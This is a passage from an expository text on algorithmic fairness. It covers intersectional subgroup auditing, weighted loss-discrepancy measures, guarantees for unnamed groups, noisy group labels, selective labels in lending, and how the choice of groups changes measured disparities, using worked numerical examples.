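Pooling works best when a combined group resembles the larger groups it belongs to. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe cases where it does not resemble them. As Herlihy and colleagues explain, Crenshaw argued that the discrimination Black women face cannot be understood as race or gender discrimination alone.

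In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues give an extreme example. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The max-norm is zero if the auditor compares men with women and Black people with white people, but 50 points if the auditor compares the four combinations of race and gender. Real cases are less extreme, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports evidence that common fairness methods often satisfy limits on single attributes but substantially violate them for combinations.

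The obvious remedy is to check every combination, but 18 yes-or-no attributes have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always find the unfairly treated group, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. They also show that the search is equivalent to a familiar prediction problem, for which ordinary software often works well:

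1. Record the classifier's decision for each person.
2. Train a second model to predict those decisions from the protected attributes alone.
3. If it predicts better than guessing, check the acceptance rates of the people for whom it predicts rejection and of those for whom it predicts acceptance.

In the example, predicting rejection for Black women and acceptance for everyone else is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the classifier accepts half of all people, the accuracy of such a prediction for a disadvantaged group is:

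1/2 + 2 × (group's share of the population) × (group's disparity)

For Black women, this gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75. The most accurate prediction therefore identifies the group with the largest *size-weighted* disparity, which may not be the one with the largest disparity.

Kearns and colleagues train a fair model using a game like the one in minimax training. They tested this method on 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected attributes such as racial composition. The results suggest that a model can satisfy limits on a very large collection of groups and still make useful predictions. The researchers measured both fairness and accuracy on the training data, so the test does not show how well the limits would hold for new communities.

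As with any weighting by group size, the limit can leave a small group unprotected. A limit of 0.02 would let the school with four districts reject every applicant from West, because West's weighted disparity would be 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

### Taking the maximum over every possible group

Kearns and colleagues consider only groups that protected attributes can define. They point out that no imperfect classifier can treat every conceivable group equally, because it is always unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

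In *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, Khani, Raghunathan and Liang ask what an analyst can still measure over all possible groups, without a list of attributes. Their measure is:

max over all g of w(g) × |average loss in g − average loss overall|

They prove that if every group has a weight of 1, no method can reliably estimate this from a finite sample, because even a very large sample may contain nobody from some tiny group with very high losses. Estimation becomes possible if each group's weight is w(g) = pᵏ, where p is the group's share of the population and 0 < k ≤ 1. It is also fast, because the analyst can sort people by loss, and the worst group is always everyone above or everyone below some point in the list.

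A small k protects small groups better but requires much more data. The table shows how much more data their bound requires to halve the estimation error. It also shows the largest possible disparity for groups of three sizes when the measure is 0.1 and losses range from 0 to 1.

| k | Data needed to halve the error | Group of 50% | Group of 10% | Group of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times as much | 0.20 | No limit | No limit |
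| 1/2 | 64 times as much | 0.14 | 0.32 | No limit |
| 1/4 | 1,024 times as much | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Kearns and colleagues' weights correspond to k = 1, except that they apply only to groups defined by protected attributes.

Another weakness of a maximum over all groups is that it depends only on the list of individual losses. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. With k = 1/2, the worst group is everyone the model got wrong, and the measure is √0.1 × 0.9 = 0.28. The result is the same whether those people all belong to one ethnic minority or come from every group equally.

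Khani and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which averages the losses of people with the same protected attributes and then takes the variance of those averages. They halved this variance on four datasets by penalising it in training, which raised the average loss by about 1–2%. But this measure again requires a list of attributes.

### A guarantee for groups nobody has named

Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair for All*, take a different approach and prove a minimum accuracy for every possible group. They use a lottery over classifiers that maximises the sum of the logarithms of each person's chance of a correct classification. This is proportional fairness with individuals in place of groups. For every group g:

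accuracy on g ≥ (g's share of the data) × (best available accuracy on g)²

One of their examples shows how this can help when an employer has no record of gender. The employer assigns candidates to one of two jobs using either of two traits. Suppose the first trait indicates the right job for every woman and the second for every man, and the traits agree for half of each gender. If the employer uses the first trait for everyone, all the women but only half of the men get the right job. If the employer tosses a coin to choose the trait, men and women both have a 75% chance, on average, of getting the right job. Overall accuracy is 75% either way.

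The guarantee is weak. For a group with 10% of the data and a best available accuracy of 90%, it ensures an accuracy of only 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.1%. For yes-or-no predictions, a coin toss would be right half the time in every group, so the guarantee beats guessing only for groups that make up more than half the data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every perfectly classifiable group an accuracy above its share of the data in all cases. In their experiments, small groups did much better than the guarantee. Overall accuracy on Florida reoffending data was 64%, compared with 75% for ordinary logistic regression.

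They get stronger results by considering only groups that a linear rule can separate from everyone else. Their second method limits how many more errors the model makes on each such group than the group's own best classifier would. On the Florida data, it roughly halved the largest excess, with an overall accuracy of 70%. But group size matters here too, because they count excess errors as a fraction of the whole dataset. A margin of 1% would allow the model to be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data.

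Unlisted groups cause the same problem in rankings. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) describes tests of methods that balance a ranking by age and sex, and notes that the methods offer no guarantee for housing status, which they did not use. It argues that adding random noise to the ranking can give more balanced results across unrecorded attributes.

### When group labels are wrong

Even a complete list of groups is not enough if records place people in the wrong ones. Suppose 100 applicants belong to group A and 900 to group B, with selection rates of 10% and 30%. A clerk records one in ten members of each group as belonging to the other:

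| Recorded group | True members of A | True members of B | Apparent selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 20% |
| B | 10 | 810 | 29.8% |

The apparent gap is about 10 points, half the true gap. The error rate is the same for both groups, but it affects the smaller group far more because half the people recorded as A belong to B.

The errors also weaken any attempt to fix the disparity. Suppose an employer reserves ten of the top 100 positions in a ranking for people recorded as A. If everyone with the same label is equally likely to be picked, an average of five of those ten positions will go to members of B. About one true member of A will appear among the other 90, so A will have about six positions in total.

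An employer who knows the error rates can work with probabilities. A person recorded as A has a 50% chance of belonging to A, and a person recorded as B has about a 1.2% chance. Including 18 people recorded as A would bring the expected number of true members of A to ten, but the actual number could easily be eight or twelve, so the ranking would often miss its target. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) studies this kind of problem and includes a proof that existing fair-ranking algorithms combined with rounding are not sufficient. A softer norm can reduce how far wrong labels shift an allocation, but it cannot recover the true group rates.

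### When only the selected have outcomes

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can make unfair decisions look perfectly fair. Suppose two groups each include 100 people who would repay. The lender approves 80 of them in the first group and 40 in the second, so the true gap in their approval rates is 40 percentage points. But the lender can identify good borrowers only among the people it approved, so it measures an approval rate of 100% in both groups and a gap of zero, however large the true gap is.

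The lender could use a model to predict whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions also distort the comparison. If fairness means that the groups should be equally likely to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that:

apparent gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂)

Here r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average prediction error among its rejected applicants. Suppose the model overestimates repayment by 10 points in both groups, and the lender rejects 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. The first group's figure is then too high by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points and the second's by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the apparent gap is wrong by 4 points. Equal prediction errors do not cancel if the rejection rates differ, and the group that the lender rejects most often has the least reliable figure.

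Their algorithm therefore encourages the lender to approve some risky applicants to learn how they behave. In a lending simulation, it kept the true gap in approval rates among good borrowers between 3 and 5 points, while methods that relied only on approved applicants left gaps of 30 points or more. But it reduced the lender's total reward by about a quarter. In a simulation of school admissions, with a different definition of fairness, no method reached the target of 5 points. The approach also requires that everyone has some chance of approval, which may be unacceptable when a wrong approval could endanger others.

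The experiments used two groups. For more than two, Valdrighi and colleagues define the gap as the largest group value minus the smallest. The groups with the largest and smallest predicted values may not be those with the largest and smallest true values, so the equation for two groups becomes an inequality. To guarantee a true gap of at most 5 points, they require the apparent gap to be at most 2.5 points and each group's rejection rate times its error bound, summed over all groups, to be at most 2.5 points. With 20 groups, these products can average only 0.125 points. Limiting each product to 1.25 points would be enough, because only two groups determine the gap.

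### Who draws the list?

Even with perfect data, the maximum depends on where someone draws the lines between groups. At the school, different ways of grouping the same 200 admissions give different results:

| Groups | Largest disparity in selection rates | Largest disparity in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Four districts | West, −14 points | North, +8 points |
| South and West merged | South and West, −7.3 points | South and West, −11 points |
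| North split into two equal halves | West, −14 points | West, −7 points |

Merging groups can never increase the largest distance from the overall selection rate, because the merged group's rate is an average of its parts. A school that publishes selection rates could nearly halve its reported disparity by merging South with West, without admitting any more pupils from either. If disparity is measured in shares instead, the disparities of the merged groups add up, so merging two groups that are both short of places can increase the maximum.

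Splitting a group can reveal a hidden disparity. If West consists of a town and a rural area with 50 applicants each, and all six successful pupils live in the town, the rural area's selection rate is zero and its disparity is −20 points. But smaller groups make the estimates less reliable, and at some point the disparities stop being informative. If every applicant were a separate group, each rejected pupil would be 20 points below the overall rate and each admitted pupil 80 points above it, whichever 200 pupils the school chose.

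No formula can determine how finely to divide a population into groups. Kearns and colleagues note that the number of possible divisions grows exponentially, and that it may not be possible to identify the important groups in advance. Krishnaswamy and colleagues add that a category based on shared culture or ethnicity may contain hidden subgroups with very different social and economic circumstances. Lum and colleagues regard choosing groups as a judgement that requires knowing how people will use the model.

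Whoever makes that judgement also decides who can count as worst off. If school officials list only the four districts, a poor neighbourhood in North has no entry in the disparity vector. The school could reject every child from that neighbourhood while North as a whole still had the highest selection rate.
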